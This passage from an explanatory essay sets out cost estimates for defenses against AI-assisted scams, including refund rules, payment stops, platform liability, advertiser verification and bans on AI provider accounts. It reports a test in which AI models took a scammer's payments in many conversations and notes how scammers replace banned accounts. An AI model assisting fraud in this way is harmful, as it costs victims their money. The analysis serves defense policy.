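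Honest customers face more warnings and delays, mainly on cryptocurrency, foreign and other high-risk payments, but there is no clear sign that people use bank transfers less. They also don't seem to have become careless because they expect a refund. The PSR (2026) reports that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution in the refund rule's first 18 months, and a survey found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule.

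If banks stop 21% of payments, scammers must persuade more people for each payment they receive. With AI, the cost of persuasion rises from $196 to $247 per payment received, an increase of about $52. With human workers, it would have risen by $193. AI thus weakens this defense by making it cheaper to replace a victim whose payment the bank stopped.

Finding mule accounts sooner still raises fraudsters' costs when AI replaces human labor. If a mule account costs $300, closing it after one payment instead of two adds $150 to the cost per paying victim, whether a person or AI persuaded the victim. AI can help open a replacement account only if its fake documents and faces get past the bank's checks.

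### Making platforms and phone companies responsible

The UK rule divides the cost of refunds between two payment firms. A social network that ran the scammer's advertisement pays nothing, even if the scammer paid to run it. DomainTools argues that technology companies also tolerate fake accounts because product teams want fast user growth and think security checks slow it down.

Lawmakers have begun to change these incentives. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes banks and phone companies pay for certain phishing losses if they neglected specified duties, such as filtering scam texts. It doesn't cover scams in which the victim authorized the payment, so it leaves out romance-baiting. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, allows fines of more than A$50 million for companies that fail to take reasonable steps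 against scams. Its duties apply only to industries that the government designates, starting with banks, phone companies and some digital platforms.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives the largest platforms a duty to keep out fraudulent advertisements and leaves the details to codes from the regulator Ofcom. European Union negotiators agreed in November 2025 that a platform should compensate a bank that refunds a victim if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The agreement also requires financial advertisers on very large platforms to show that they are authorized to offer their services.

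There is much less evidence on these measures than on the UK's refund rule. At the end of 2026, the PSR plans to publish figures on which platforms scammers use to reach victims. Those figures should at least show which companies could prevent the most fraud.

Scammers can get around advertiser verification by buying accounts. DomainTools found a shop selling trusted Google Ads agency accounts for up to €300 to buyers who wanted to avoid Google's restrictions. Suppose an account costs $300 and brings in 1,000 chats before Google closes it, and one chat in 50 produces a payer. The account then costs 30 cents per chat, or $15 per payer. If Google closed it after 50 chats, it would cost $300 per payer. Verification therefore adds little to a scammer's costs unless the platform also removes bad advertisers quickly, which liability encourages it to do.

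AI can help a fraudulent advertiser produce convincing documents and a plausible company website, and it can write new advertisements as fast as a platform removes old ones. Much of the burden of verification falls on small honest businesses, which have fewer staff to handle the paperwork and may lose sales while they wait for approval.

### Refusals, bans and open models

Companies that develop AI models can also make AI labor more expensive for scammers by training models to refuse to take part in fraud, watching for suspicious use and closing scammers' accounts.

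If a scammer pays $20 for an account with an AI provider and the provider closes it after 20 chats, replacing it adds $1 per chat, or $50 per paying victim if one chat in 50 leads to a payment. DomainTools found a shop that sells ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok accounts alongside email and social media accounts, so a banned scammer may be able to buy a new account instead of setting one up.

A scammer who gets a refusal knows immediately to try another model. The concessions that Squire observed are harder to spot, since nothing in Claude Sonnet 5.5's or GPT-6.1 Sol Pro's messages showed a problem. A scammer could waste many conversations before noticing that a model chats pleasantly but never collects the money.

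Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, limit how much controls on model access can raise a fraudster's costs. In Squire's test, the six open models took the buyer's money in 76% of conversations, compared with 40% for the four closed models.

A scammer will put up with bans only if closed models are better at fraud. If an open model persuades as many people for the same price, safeguards on closed models add nothing to the cost of a fraud. If it persuades only half as many, a scammer who has to use it needs 100 chats per payer instead of 50, and the safeguards add $196. The value of the safeguards therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones in persuasion, which may differ from their lag in coding or mathematics.

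Without any usable AI model, the scammer would have to return to human workers, which would cost an extra $530 per payer. Forcing that return was probably the most that controls on models could ever have achieved, and they can no longer do so because capable open models are already available. Safeguards on new closed models can still delay scammers' access to better ones. These safeguards burden honest users when a model wrongly refuses a request, such as writing an example for a fraud-awareness course, and when a company scans their conversations for signs of abuse.

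### The cost per successful fraud

The table uses the AI-run scam with 50 chats per payer. The figures are illustrative because most depend on asking prices and on how quickly a site or bank closes accounts.

| Defense | Assumption | Added cost per payer | Main burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check on chat accounts | $30 per identity | $150 | Sharing documents and face scans |
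| Device attestation | $50 phone, five accounts each | Up to $50 | Having a supported device |
| Personhood credential | $14 to $25 to rent | $70–125 | Enrolling, and exclusion of those who can't |
| Stopping payments | 21% stopped | $52 | Warnings and delays |
| Finding mule accounts sooner | $300 account, one payment instead of two | $150 | Wrongly frozen accounts |
| Advertiser verification | $300 account, 50 to 1,000 chats | $15–300 | Paperwork for small businesses |
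| Safeguards on closed models | Open model half to equally persuasive | $0–196 | Wrong refusals and monitoring |

No single one of these defenses raises the scammer's costs by the $530 that AI saved. Together they add about $360 per payer if the scammer has to rent credentials at $25 each, banks stop 21% of payments, and mule accounts last for one payment instead of two. A scam that takes $1,000 from each victim would still make money.

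Smaller scams would not survive this. If one target in 50 pays $70, renting credentials at $14 each would use up all the takings. Cheap AI newly makes it possible to hold long conversations for small sums, and a modest charge per account could make this kind of fraud unprofitable again. Scammers who can take someone's life savings could afford the same charge, so defenses against them have to block the transfer of money.
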